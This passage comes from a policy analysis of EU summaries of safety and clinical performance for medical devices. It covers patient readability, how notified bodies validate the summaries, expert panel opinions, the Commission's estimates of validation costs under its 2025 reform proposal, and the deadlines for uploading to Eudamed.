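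The patient part follows the same order but leaves out the list of standards and covers training only if patients handle the device. It should explain how the company controls the risks and what to do about a suspected side effect. It should also state whether the device is new or has a track record, and whether the evidence comes from the device itself or from an equivalent one. The group warns against misleading patients about the strength of the evidence, including by omission. It recommends describing alternatives in general terms and advising patients to talk to a health professional.

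Writers should assume that patients have no medical training, and put the everyday word first with the medical term in brackets. The invented entry on the knee implant could become:

> In a study of 400 people who had this implant, about 3 in every 100 needed another operation within five years because the implant had come loose.

Rewriting for patients often makes the text longer because, as Friedrich notes, many risks need a sentence or two of explanation rather than a simpler word. The writer can save space by leaving out details that patients don't need. A surgeon needs to know about every accessory for inserting a hip implant, but a patient is probably more interested in what the operation involves. Friedrich also finds that many manufacturers copy the intended purpose from the instructions for use, which leaves the medical terms unexplained.

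The group recommends testing the patient part for readability, for example on lay people, but lets each company choose its method. The cheap option is software. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which normally runs from 0 to 100, uses only the length of sentences and words:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores are meant to indicate easier text, but the formula does not measure whether readers know the words. "The stent may thrombose" has four words and five syllables, and scores 97. "A blood clot may form inside the stent and stop blood from reaching the heart muscle" scores 90, although far more people would understand it. The Flesch-Kincaid test converts the same two measurements into an American school grade and has the same flaw. Both also work less well for languages other than English, which is a serious limitation for a European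 document.

Friedrich considers a test on lay readers more robust if the company does it properly. The readers should resemble the likely audience, which generally rules out the company's own employees. The company should write the plan in advance, justify the number of readers statistically, and decide which later changes to the summary would require a new test. The guide contains none of these conditions, so a company that showed the text to a few colleagues, or ran it through a word processor, could still report that it had tested readability.

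There seems to be no published study of how readable SSCPs are. The nearest evidence is *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Equitable Healthcare Access*, which covers 16 American documents written for breast implant patients, from three manufacturers. Their average Flesch score was 43, and their average grade level was 13.1, roughly the first year of college. *Assessing Readability of FDA-Required Labeling for Breast Implants* (Powell, Krivanek and colleagues, 2023) gives the recommended level for patient material as sixth to seventh grade. These figures depend on formulas like Flesch's, and they may not carry over to Europe because the manufacturers were writing under the FDA's rules. Still, they suggest that requiring companies to write for patients is not enough to make the result easy to read.

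### Complaints about length and copied text

Notified bodies, which read the drafts, think many SSCPs are too long. *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules*, an April 2026 paper from their European association, Team-NB, describes many of them as "excessively long and complex" and as new documents rather than summaries. It says they have become inaccessible to lay readers, which defeats their purpose. About 50 experts contributed to the paper, but it gives no page counts, so the size of the problem is unclear.

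Team-NB blames the excessive length of SSCPs on a lack of guidance that they should be true summaries of the clinical evaluation report. The existing guide probably adds to the problem because it sets minimum contents but no maximum length, whereas the FDA gives US applicants a target length for their summaries. The guide lists 13 items to report for each study done before CE marking, so a company with six such studies has 78 items to report. Moving these details to an annex would shorten the main text while keeping them available to doctors.

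Doctors have a different complaint. In June 2026, BioMed Alliance objected that current policy makes manufacturers copy text word for word from their clinical evaluation reports, which leaves the summaries hard to follow for anyone unused to regulatory language. This overstates the rule, because the guide specifies where the information should come from but does not require companies to keep the wording. Its advice on explaining medical terms to patients would make little sense if they had to.

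Companies may still have good reason to copy. The notified body checks the draft against the file, and a sentence that matches the file word for word is the easiest to approve. A writer who changes "aseptic loosening" to "the implant may come loose without an infection" gives the assessor something to query. Copying could also explain some of the length Team-NB complains about, because companies write clinical evaluation reports for assessors, who need far more detail than surgeons or patients do.

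## How a notified body checks the European summary

Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guide, a notified body validates an SSCP by determining that the draft contains all the required elements, presents them accurately and agrees with the latest version of the relevant technical documentation.

The notified body's separate and bigger job is to decide whether the file shows that the device is safe and performs as intended, and the certificate depends on that decision. The PIP scandal suggests that a summary could match the file and still mislead readers.

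According to BSI's *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP)* (2023), a presentation the notified body gave to manufacturers, a technical or clinical specialist checks the summary while assessing the clinical part of the file. A clinician on BSI's staff is responsible for deciding whether the clinical evidence is adequate. BSI assesses the source documents before it validates the matching parts of the summary, so a validated SSCP means at least that someone has examined the evidence behind it.

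### Class III devices and most class IIb implants

For a heart valve or a hip implant, the check takes place before the notified body issues a certificate. At BSI, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer includes a draft SSCP in the technical documentation it submits.
2. A specialist assesses the clinical data, compares the draft with them and sends the manufacturer questions. BSI's flow chart shows three rounds.
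3. The manufacturer revises the draft, which BSI says is often necessary.
4. The specialist records the validation on a standard form and asks for a final version with exactly the same content as the validated draft.
5. The staff clinician rules on the clinical evidence, and a panel decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. BSI uploads the summary when it registers the certificate.

BSI bases its validation checklist on the group's guide. According to the presentation, reviewers look at the following:

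| Subject | What BSI expects |
|---|---|
| Content | Everything that Article 32 and the guide list |
| Data | Agreement with the clinical evaluation report, test reports, risk management file and reports on data gathered after sale |
| Patient part | A part for patients, or a justification in the file for leaving it out |
| Readability | Simple wording, backed by a test on lay readers or a software score |
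| Devices covered | A completed assessment of every device in the summary |

BSI treats the guide's recommendations on content, style and readability as minimum requirements, so its clients have less freedom than the guide's "should" implies. None of these checks covers the quality of the trials, which is the clinician's responsibility. BSI doesn't specify whether reviewers trace every figure to its source or only a selection. In a summary with hundreds of figures, that could greatly affect how many errors they find.

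### Sutures, plates and other lower-risk implants

For lower-risk implants (class IIa, and class IIb implants such as sutures, staples and bone plates), notified bodies examine the file of at least one representative device from each group before certification and sample others later. The manufacturer submits a draft SSCP for every device, but the notified body only has to validate one before it issues the certificate. It must validate each of the others at least once before the certificate expires.

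BSI gives the example of a company that makes metal plates for broken bones in the foot, elbow and fibula. The company has to write a separate summary for each plate, because BSI cannot validate part of a summary. BSI picks the foot plate, examines its file, validates its summary and issues a certificate that covers all three plates. The guide tells notified bodies to upload all the summaries with the certificate, so the public can read the elbow and fibula summaries before anyone outside the company has checked them.

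It is unclear how notified bodies can keep up with the deferred checks. Team-NB says notified bodies assess the files of only 5% to 15% of the medium-risk devices in each group during surveillance, and that groups often contain more than 100 devices. If they sampled implants at that rate, they would never check most of the waiting summaries. They would have to examine many more files to meet the guide's deadline.

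The revision history, the last section of the part for health professionals, shows whether a notified body has validated the summary. The guide's template for the patient part has no such entry, so a patient who reads only that part would not know. Team-NB still considers an unvalidated summary better than none, since the document is meant to inform the public. That seems right, provided the company states on the first page whether the summary has been validated.

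When a manufacturer revises a summary that the notified body has never validated, the notified body can defer the check again. If it has validated an earlier version, it should check the revised one against the manufacturer's latest periodic safety update report, which covers data gathered after sale.

### Four mistakes in a summary

The invented knee implant from the drafting rules can illustrate the check. Its file records 12 repeat operations for loosening among 400 patients within five years, a rate of 3.0%.

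Suppose the file also records nerve damage in eight patients, but the SSCP omits it. Validation should catch this, because the summary should include at least the same side effects as the instructions for use, and the reviewer has both documents. But if the company never put the nerve damage in its file, the summary would match the file and validation would not detect the omission. The notified body could then discover the nerve damage only by questioning the file, for example by searching the medical literature for reports the company had missed.

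A miscopied rate is the easiest mistake to catch. If the writer types 0.3% instead of 3.0%, the summary contradicts the clinical evaluation report, and a reviewer who compares the two figures will see the discrepancy.

An error is much harder to catch when the summary accurately copies a rate from a flawed study. In the example, 40 of the 400 patients did not complete five years of follow-up. Suppose ten of them had loose implants replaced at other hospitals and the company never heard about it. The true number of repeat operations would be 22, or 5.5%, but both the file and the summary would give the rate as 3.0%. Validation should not be expected to catch this, because the summary matches the file. The clinician assessing the evidence ought to ask what happened to the missing patients. Validation still offers some protection, because the guide tells companies to report how many patients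 completed follow-up and the study's limitations. A reviewer should object if the summary leaves out the file's discussion of the missing patients.

The notified body validates the summary in only one language, which it agrees with the manufacturer, and uploads the translations without validating them. The manufacturer is supposed to ensure through its quality system that they are correct. If the validated English summary warns surgeons not to use the implant in patients with a nickel allergy, and the Portuguese translation omits the word "not", the notified body will not catch the mistake. It might notice a careless translation process when it audits the quality system, but it has no duty to read the Portuguese sentence. Many patients and some doctors will therefore rely on a text that only the manufacturer has checked.

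### A second opinion from expert panels

Outsiders cannot read the technical documentation, so they have few ways to tell how well notified bodies judge it. The best public evidence comes from the *clinical evaluation consultation procedure*, in which independent experts review a notified body's assessment before the body issues a certificate. The procedure covers class III implants and class IIb powered devices that deliver or remove medicines.

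Most of those devices are exempt. A notified body does not have to consult the experts about a certificate renewal, a modification of a device that the same manufacturer already sells for the same purpose, or a device that meets an EU specification for its clinical evaluation. The modification must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. *Key Takeaways From The EU MDR Expert Panels' First Published Scientific Opinions* (Kebede and Fink, 2023) reports that notified bodies submitted 215 notifications between April 2021 and June 2022. They requested a consultation in only 24 cases, and the rest were modifications.

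The notified body must reach its own favourable conclusion before the consultation starts. It then sends its assessment report, along with the manufacturer's clinical evaluation and follow-up documents, to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, which coordinates the panels. Screening experts have 21 days to decide whether the case needs an opinion. They consider how novel the device is, whether devices of its kind raise health concerns, and whether serious incidents have increased. If they want an opinion, a panel of specialists must deliver it within 60 days of the start of the consultation. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the experts asked for an opinion in 11 of the 115 cases they screened that year.

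The notified body must consider the opinion but can depart from it with a full justification. According to the standard text in the European Commission's *Expert decision and opinion* (2025), the notified body may respond to a critical opinion by advising the manufacturer to take steps such as narrowing the device's intended purpose, running another study or changing the SSCP.

*How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* (Hoogervorst, Nelissen and colleagues, July 2026) states that expert panels had disagreed with notified bodies in most published opinions. It cites Fink's *Clinical evidence under the EU MDR* (2023), an article giving the notified bodies' perspective. Fink's article counts ten opinions up to October 2023, only one of which agreed with the notified body.

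So the statement rests on nine out of ten opinions, and the count was almost three years old when Hoogervorst and colleagues used it. The panels finalised six more opinions in 2024, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2024*, and 14 in 2025. There seems to be no newer count of disagreements, and a new one would be incomplete because many of the opinions are unpublished. In August, EMA (2026) listed 16 that it would publish only after the notified bodies had finished assessing the devices, the oldest dating from November 2024.

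In most of the opinions, the panels thought the studies had too few patients or too weak a design to support the claimed uses, and they found long-term data poor or absent. They also criticised literature searches that had missed important publications. Fink notes that the notified bodies had approved this work. These are real examples of the third mistake above, because an SSCP based on such a file would leave out the same publications and still pass validation.

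But nine out of ten is not an error rate for notified bodies in general, because the screening experts select devices that are novel or worrying, and evidence on those is likely to be thinner than usual. A large share of the sample also involves a single notified body, which was the subject of at least four of the first ten opinions on the European Commission's list of published opinions.

Disagreement doesn't mean that a device was unsafe, either. Kebede and Fink, who also reviewed ten opinions, found that no panel fully agreed with the notified body, but that some still accepted the balance of benefit and risk. The number of disagreements therefore depends on how much criticism counts as disagreement. Panels and notified bodies may also apply different standards. According to EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025), the experts said that they judge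 scientific validity and clinical logic rather than interpret the law. A notified body has to decide whether the evidence meets the legal requirements, which can be less demanding.

A panel's agreement would not settle the matter, because the panels look at only part of the file. *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels* (Watson and Richmond, 2024) examined the members of four panels and the first ten opinions. Most members were clinicians, and few had strong expertise in engineering or biology. The panels received only clinical documents, and four of the seven opinions from 2022 did not discuss laboratory or animal evidence. Watson and Richmond point out that metal hips and PIP breast implants failed because of problems with their design and materials, which clinical data may be slow to reveal.

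Notified bodies appear to have accepted weaker evidence for some novel implants than specialists in the field would. This is worrying because doctors have the least other information about these devices. These cases are little evidence of how notified bodies routinely assess familiar products.

Outsiders generally can't find out how a notified body responded to criticism in a panel's opinion. In 2022, *Commentary on the European Medicines Agency's extended mandate* expected notified bodies' reasons for departing from an opinion to become public. In April 2026, Team-NB reported that these reasons still did not appear alongside the opinions and asked for them to be published. Even the panels aren't told whether anyone followed their advice, according to EMA's summary of the workshop.

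An SSCP reader is even worse off, because the published opinions leave out the names of the device and the manufacturer, and the group's guide contains no instruction for manufacturers to mention an opinion in the summary. A surgeon could read that a notified body had validated the SSCP for a new heart implant without learning that a panel of cardiologists had found the implant's follow-up data inadequate. The FDA left a similar gap when it omitted its reviewers' opposition from the SSED for the nerve stimulator. A link in the SSCP's clinical evidence section to the opinion and the notified body's response would close the European gap with little effort.

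### Certificates with conditions

A notified body that has doubts about a device can still approve it but restrict its intended purpose, shorten the certificate's validity or require a specific follow-up study.

Notified bodies seem to use these options rarely. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) asked 40 notified bodies about class III and class IIb implantable devices they assessed between August 2012 and May 2021. Thirteen replied, and three of those had issued certificates with conditions (25, four and three certificates). The notified bodies that could estimate their totals had issued about 2,600 certificates, so conditions applied to roughly 1%.

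These results are weak evidence about current practice because two-thirds of the notified bodies did not answer, some figures were estimates, and the certificates were issued under the old directives. The MDR refers more explicitly to conditions, so their use may have changed.

One notified body described three new technologies: an implantable glucose sensor, a pacemaker without leads and a radioactive seed for treating cancer. The body required the manufacturers to enter every implant in a registry, run a follow-up study and report every three months. As a result of the studies, one device lost its certificate, one stayed on sale without further restrictions, and the manufacturer of the other had to continue its study. Approval without these conditions could have left the first device on the market for longer.

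The guide to the SSCP has no separate item for conditions on the certificate, so a reader of an SSCP might learn that a follow-up study was under way but not that the notified body had required it. Eudamed is supposed to make the conditions public along with the certificates.

### Paid by the manufacturer

Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies. Team-NB says manufacturers routinely ask several for proposals and compare prices and services. A notified body known for rejecting weak evidence could therefore lose clients to a more lenient one, even if none of its staff consciously favours a client.

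Notified bodies don't all reach the same conclusions. *“Appropriateness” of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745* describes interviews with eight notified body representatives about a new, non-implantable class IIb device. Two were willing to accept an evaluation based on non-clinical data. Two others favoured a clinical investigation but thought data from an equivalent device might be enough. The answer depended on the notified body, or even on the reviewer. BioMed Alliance (2025) also complains that manufacturers cannot count on consistent results for devices of the same type.

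The Commission wants to widen the category of "well-established" technologies, which face lighter evidence requirements. Team-NB has warned that this could start a "race to the bottom" in which notified bodies compete for business by accepting doubtful claims that a device belongs in the category. Team-NB has an interest in preserving its members' work, but its warning is more credible because it reflects badly on them.

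Notified bodies in the survey by Dobrzynska and colleagues reported 327 rejections, about 11% of the decisions they could count. One body issued 563 certificates and rejected no applications, while another issued 441 and rejected 75. The first may have been more lenient, but it may also have had better applicants, or more companies that withdrew before receiving a formal refusal. No study seems to have directly examined whether payment by manufacturers affects the decisions.

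The main safeguard is official designation, because losing it would harm a notified body far more than losing a client. The rules also limit how closely it can work with a manufacturer. Dobrzynska and colleagues say it may not advise a company on its plans for gathering evidence, because it would later have to judge the results. Newer guidance encourages "structured dialogue" before and during an assessment, according to Fink. This may make it hard to distinguish explaining the requirements from giving advice.

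After designation, national authorities inspect notified bodies every year and observe some of their audits. Notified bodies also undergo a full reassessment every five years, which the Commission proposes to replace with joint European assessments every two years. Team-NB objects to the extra work. It also reports that disputes over how to correct a problem often remain unresolved for more than two years, which suggests that the current supervision is slow as well as burdensome.

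Liability is a weaker safeguard because it falls mainly on the manufacturer. The MDR entitles people to claim compensation for damage caused by a defective device, and requires the manufacturer to have enough financial coverage for its potential liability. The Commission has proposed deleting this provision in its simplification of the law. Team-NB worries that injured patients would then seek compensation from notified bodies more often, particularly if the manufacturer was insolvent, and that insurance would become more expensive. Greater exposure to claims might make notified bodies more careful about certifying devices. It would probably do less to make SSCPs accurate, because a patient would usually have to connect an injury to the device itself, and few could show that a misleading summary had caused it.

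## What the check costs and whether to keep it

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that notified bodies stop validating SSCPs as a separate step, mainly to save manufacturers money. *Cost-savings* (2025), a Commission staff paper published with the proposal, puts the cost of drafting and translating one SSCP at €42,000 to €70,000. A notified body charges about €1,200 to €4,000 to validate it for the first time.

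The check therefore adds roughly 3% to 10% to what the company spends on an SSCP. The low end is a €2,076 fee on a €70,000 summary, and the high end is a €4,068 fee on a €42,000 one. The median fee is €2,745. The low end would fall to about 2% with a €1,200 fee, but that fee is for the equivalent summaries of diagnostic tests, such as HIV tests.

Most of the larger sum is for translation. The Commission's middle estimate is €56,000, of which €6,000 is for writing and €50,000 for translation. Validation costs almost half as much as writing, but companies spend about 18 times as much on translation as on validation, and nobody outside the company checks the translations. Efforts to make SSCPs cheaper should start with translation.

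The fee is also small next to the other costs of getting a high-risk device onto the market. The same paper assumes that a notified body charges about €75,000 to certify one, and that gathering clinical evidence for a new implant or class III device costs €1.5 million. Validation adds less than 4% to the certification cost and less than 0.2% to the cost of clinical evidence. The fees could still be a burden for a company with many devices and modest sales. Validating twenty summaries would cost about €55,000 at the median fee, plus up to €48,000 a year for updates.

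### Where the €20.7 million comes from

The Commission estimates that ending the first validation would save €20.7 million. It had no direct count of SSCPs, so it used periodic safety update reports instead, assuming that companies group their devices the same way in both documents. Figures from 26 notified bodies showed 4,402 of these reports for implants and class III devices. The Commission added 50% to cover the other notified bodies and multiplied the resulting 6,603 by the median fee.

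| Summaries | Number validated | Median fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III devices and class IIb implants | 6,603 | €2,745 | €18.1 million |
| Class IIa implants | about 32 of 649 | €2,745 | €0.1 million |
| Diagnostic tests | 1,506 | €1,675 | €2.5 million |
| **Total** | | | **€20.7 million** |

The second row is partly guesswork. The Commission's total adds up only if notified bodies validate about 5% of the summaries for class IIa implants, presumably because they examine only a sample of those files. The total uses the median fee. It would be €15.5 million with the lowest fees and €31.4 million with the highest.

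This saving doesn't recur, because a notified body does the initial validation of each summary only once. Companies that have already paid for it won't get their money back if the law changes, and many will have paid by then because the deadlines for moving older devices to the MDR are near. New devices would bring much smaller savings each year.

The recurring saving from no longer checking updated versions is estimated separately at about €20 million a year, of which €16 million is for SSCPs. This estimate assumes that every summary changes once a year, but companies revise an SSCP only if necessary, so it is probably too high. If half of the summaries changed in a given year, the saving would be about €10 million.

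The €65 million total in the paper's table combines the one-off €20.7 million, the yearly €20 million and €24.4 million from shorter documents. The total is hard to use because it mixes one year's savings with one-off savings.

About €13 million of the savings from shorter documents would come from dropping the part for patients. The Commission assumes that this part takes up a fifth of the pages and that only 16% of SSCPs have one. That share looks low, given how many implants should have a patient part under the official guide. If the real share is higher, companies would save more, and a larger number of patients would lose their summary. On the Commission's assumptions, writing and translating the patient part costs about €11,200 per SSCP, four times the median fee for the check.

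### What the Commission wants to change

The changes are in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, which would amend Article 32 of the MDR.

| | Current law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that need an SSCP | Class III devices and all implants, with few exceptions | The same, minus class IIa implants and "well-established technology" devices |
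| Check | The notified body validates the summary | No separate validation, but the draft still goes to the notified body with the file |
| Patient part | Required where relevant | Not required |
| Making the summary available in Eudamed | The notified body | The manufacturer |

The exemption for well-established technologies is the hardest to assess because its scope depends on how people apply the definition. The criteria include a simple, common and stable design and no past association with safety problems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EU Commission proposes much anticipated MDR and IVDR revision*. This definition would replace the lists of products in the current law.

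The Commission also wants to put well-established components of joint and spinal disc replacements in a lower risk class, so a surgeon might find no SSCP for part of a hip implant. A clean safety record offers limited protection when a change to a familiar design introduces a danger, as happened with some metal-on-metal hips.

The Commission's estimate covers only validation fees and page counts, and seems to leave out the savings from these exemptions. At €56,000 each, the 649 summaries for class IIa implants would cost about €36 million to write and translate. That is more than the cost of validating every SSCP and every diagnostic summary for the first time, although companies have already written some of the 649.

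### How much of the check would survive

Some checking could continue even if validation ended. For a heart valve or a hip implant, a specialist at the notified body would still examine the whole file before certification, including the draft SSCP. According to the staff paper, the summary would be reviewed at that stage. A reviewer who noticed that the draft gave a lower complication rate than the clinical evaluation report could still ask the company to correct it.

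But this weakens the case for the savings. Comparing a summary with a file takes a specialist about the same time whether the notified body bills for it separately or includes it in the price of the assessment. The Commission counts the whole fee as saved, which would be right only if notified bodies stopped doing the work. If they keep doing it, companies would save little more than the cost of some forms and a separate final version.

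Updates would lose more protection. Under the staff paper, notified bodies would look at later versions during surveillance if they select the device's file. But in the same paper, the Commission proposes to end routine sampling of files during surveillance and to limit later reviews mostly to cases with a specific cause, such as a safety signal or a significant change. It would keep periodic reviews of certificates but expects them to be less detailed.

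The first SSCP for the invented knee implant correctly reports that 3.0% of patients needed a repeat operation for loosening. Three years later, new data raise the rate to 4.0%, but the writer types 0.4% in the revised summary. Under the current rules, the notified body should compare the revised summary with the latest data and catch the mistake. Under the proposal, quite possibly nobody outside the company would make that comparison.

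Having the manufacturer upload the text to Eudamed, instead of the notified body, creates a smaller risk. At present the notified body uploads the text it has validated. A manufacturer could change the text after the assessment, deliberately or by accident, and the notified body might not notice.

### Who supports the changes

The Commission's reasons go well beyond the SSCP. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the current rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and the Commission fears that they will withdraw products or launch them late, which would also hurt patients.

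The Commission argues that a separate check of the summary is redundant when the notified body already has the draft. It also argues that SSCPs repeat material from the instructions for use, which will be public in Eudamed. The second argument is stronger for diagnostic tests, where the Commission mainly applies it, than for implants. A surgeon can find an implant's warnings and risks in its instructions, but would normally go to the SSCP for an account of each clinical study.

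Manufacturers broadly want less of this paperwork. Some companies and trade associations told the Commission that the summary overlaps with other documents, and asked it to cut unnecessary validation and translation. In its detailed response to the proposal, MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' main association, lists only the reprocessing of single-use devices under the heading "Rethink", so it doesn't seem to regard the changes to the SSCP as a serious mistake.

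Notified bodies complained to the Commission that the rules on sampling files contradict the rules on validating summaries. Team-NB would rather have unvalidated summaries than none. This preference is fairly credible because its members would lose income from validation, though not much by their standards. The Commission estimates that routine file sampling costs €1.4 billion a year, about 70 times the cost of validating updates.

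Other assessors are more concerned about the reform as a whole. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of which act as notified bodies, warns in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. It would prefer to give lighter checks and lower costs to manufacturers that have shown high quality, and keep the requirements for everyone else. The association has an obvious interest in keeping the checks, but its idea could work for SSCPs. A company whose last ten summaries needed no corrections could reasonably get a lighter check on the next one.

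**Doctors** have asked for changes to the proposal. CPME, a committee that represents national medical associations, set out one set of requests in *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026). BioMed Alliance accepts that the current rules have raised costs and made essential devices harder to get, but insists that simplification must not weaken safety standards or make clinical evidence less transparent. Its complaint about unreadable, copied text suggests that doctors would gain more from better writing than from another check against the file.

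**Consumer groups** object most strongly to the loss of summaries. BEUC, an umbrella group of more than 40 national consumer organisations, calls the exemptions "an unacceptable step backwards" in *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) and says they would undermine consumers' right to information and trust in the system. BEUC wants to keep requiring summaries for the current range of devices, and to keep the requirement that they be written for patients.

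In its recommendation on the SSCP, BEUC asks for the notified body's own report on the clinical evaluation to be published, with a summary for lay readers, when the certificate appears in Eudamed. The recommendation doesn't mention validation. Unlike validation, the report would show why the notified body found the evidence good enough, and outsiders could compare it with the SSCP. Notified bodies would have to remove trade secrets first, which would cost money, and they might write more guardedly for a public audience. Even so, doctors would probably get more from the published report than from validation of the SSCP.

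### Where the proposal stands

The proposal has moved quickly, and few have opposed its general aim. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed it in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

The European Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position by early December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The member states adopted their own position in the Council on 8 December, the day of the TÜV-Verband press release.

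Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, so the final rules on SSCPs could differ from the Commission's version. Until an amendment takes effect, notified bodies must keep validating SSCPs.

### What the savings can't settle

The Commission's figures are good enough to show that validation is cheap compared with the rest of the process, but not whether it is worth the money, because they include what companies would save but not the benefit of preventing mistakes.

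Whether the check is worth its fee depends on how often it catches a serious mistake, taken here to mean one that changes a complication rate, leaves out a risk or drops a warning about who should not have the device. At the median fee, each catch costs about €275,000 if validation finds one such mistake in every 100 summaries, and about €27,000 if it finds one in every ten. The check looks like good value at €27,000, since a single summary may inform decisions about thousands of operations. At €275,000, there may be better ways to protect patients, such as following up more people who received an implant.

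Nobody seems to have published how often the check corrects a serious error. It clearly changes many drafts, but a revision could either correct a death rate or just add a missing trade name. The evidence should be in notified bodies' records, which contain their questions to manufacturers and the successive drafts. The Commission used data from notified bodies to estimate the fees. It could also have asked them for a few hundred of these records and counted the serious corrections.

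Such a count would somewhat understate the benefit. Companies presumably take more care over a summary when they know someone will compare it with the file, and the mistakes this prevents would never appear in the records.

Without that evidence, abolishing the check looks premature, but keeping all of it is also hard to justify. A sensible compromise would require the comparison before certification, when the specialist is already working on the file, and a statement in the published SSCP that it took place. After that, the notified body would check an update only if it changed the risks, the clinical results or the approved use. Companies would then avoid the fee for correcting an address or adding a model number.

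The proposal already includes another way to help the companies the Commission is most worried about. Notified bodies would have to cut their fees by at least half for the smallest businesses and by at least a quarter for other small ones. This would lower the median price of a first validation to about €1,370 for the smallest manufacturers, without removing the check for everyone else.

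## Publishing and updating the summaries

The FDA publishes an SSED on its website when it announces the approval. The regulations in the eCFR require the agency to state in the approval notice that the summary is online, that readers can ask for a copy, and how they can request a review of the decision. Critics therefore have the FDA's account of the evidence in time to challenge the decision.

The European route has more steps, partly because readers in different countries need the summary in different languages. It also depends on the Eudamed database, which was not ready when the MDR took effect in 2021. Notified bodies did not have to use the relevant part of it until 28 May 2026, and the SSCPs for some devices already on sale may not appear there until 2027.

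### Upload and translation deadlines

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) calls the main version of an SSCP the "master", to distinguish it from the translations. Its guide sets out who does what:

| Event | Manufacturer | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| First certificate | Supplies the final summary | Uploads the master with the certificate |
| The master is not in English | Supplies an English translation within 90 days of the upload | Uploads it within 15 days of receiving it |
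| Sales start in another country | Supplies any translation needed there | Uploads it within 15 days of receiving it |
| The summary changes | Submits the new version with its periodic safety update report | Uploads it within 15 days of validating it or deferring the check |
| The updated master is online | Supplies updated translations within 90 days | Uploads them within 15 days of receiving them |

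The 15-day and 90-day limits are only advice, but the law requires the notified body to upload the first SSCP with the certificate. Before selling the device in a country, the manufacturer must also check that the SSCP and any translations needed there are in Eudamed.

Even if everyone keeps to the time limits, a translation can be out of date for 105 days. If the maker of the invented knee implant changes the reported rate of repeat operations from 3.0% to 4.0% in its English master, a Portuguese patient could still see the old figure for that long. The guide doesn't tell companies to put a warning on the old translation.

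To find a summary, a reader needs the device's name or, better, its Basic UDI-DI, the code for the device family. The manufacturer must state in the instructions for use that the SSCP is in Eudamed, and should give the web address and the code. Those instructions normally go to the hospital, so a patient with an implant may have to ask for them. According to the European Commission's guide to Eudamed, each device family can have only one SSCP at a time, so a search should not return two competing texts.

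### Five years without Eudamed

In October 2019 the Commission decided that Eudamed would count as fully functional only when all six of its modules worked, and planned to launch it in May 2022. The MDR took effect a year before the planned launch, which was then delayed by several more years.

MDCG's *Guidance on harmonised administrative practices and alternative technical solutions* (2021) set out the stopgap. A manufacturer had to send its SSCP "without undue delay" to anyone who asked, or specify where the public could find it. Notified bodies could also upload summaries voluntarily once the module for certificates was available.

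This was a poor substitute for a database. A surgeon comparing four hip implants might have to check four company websites or write to four companies, and nobody could easily see which summaries were missing. As late as July 2026, Hoogervorst and colleagues warned that the clinical evidence for a high-risk implant might be impossible to obtain in practice. Doctors would then have to rely on published studies and on registries, which record how implants perform in ordinary use. But in earlier work, Hoogervorst and colleagues had found that only 68% of total knee implants appeared in at least two registries in sufficient numbers. If a registry combines several versions of an implant, good results from the common versions can also hide bad results from a rare one.

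Most of Eudamed was finished long before anyone had to use it. Under the original rules, the finished modules could not become mandatory until the module for clinical investigations was ready, and that module was badly delayed by what the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) describes as technical complexity. The 2024 law instead makes each module mandatory six months after the Commission confirms that it works. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* (2025) confirmed four modules, including the one for certificates and SSCPs.

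The resulting timetable is below. Its dates for registering devices and certificates come from *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR takes effect without a fully working Eudamed |
| 27 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its decision that four modules work |
| 28 May 2026 | Notified bodies must upload the SSCP with each new certificate |
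| 28 November 2026 | Deadline for manufacturers to register devices already on the market |
| December 2026 | Manufacturers are due to start uploading SSCPs themselves |
| 27 March 2027 | Recommended deadline for SSCPs of devices already on the market |
| 28 May 2027 | Deadline for notified bodies to enter existing certificates |

For a device already on the market, the legal duty to upload the SSCP begins when the notified body enters the certificate, which can be as late as May 2027. The recommended date in March is earlier. The duty covers only devices the manufacturer still places on the market after 28 May 2026. A company that stopped selling an implant before then apparently does not have to put a summary in Eudamed, although patients may carry the implant for decades.

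**Uploading the summary** is also becoming the manufacturer's job, although lawmakers have not yet decided on the Commission's proposal to make this change. MDCG announced in a June 2026 position paper, *Management of SS(C)P in EUDAMED after mandatory use*, that manufacturers would upload both the master and the translations. The notified body would then tick a box to identify the summary it had validated. The tick should help readers, provided the public site displays it clearly. The manufacturer will be responsible for ensuring that the uploaded text is the validated one.

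The legal basis for the switch looks awkward. MDCG relies on Article 29, which requires manufacturers to keep their device information in Eudamed up to date, but Article 32 still requires the notified body to upload the summary. A position paper cannot change the law, but the proposed amendment would remove the inconsistency.

MDCG first planned to open the new upload function in October 2026 and wanted the older devices' summaries submitted by 27 February 2027. According to *MDCG 2026-4*, a guide by OpenRegulatory, which sells document templates to manufacturers, a revised paper in October moved these dates to December and 27 March. Until the function opens, notified bodies upload only the master, and manufacturers handle translations outside Eudamed under a temporary arrangement from 2021. A patient who cannot read the master may still have to ask the manufacturer for a version in their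 own language.

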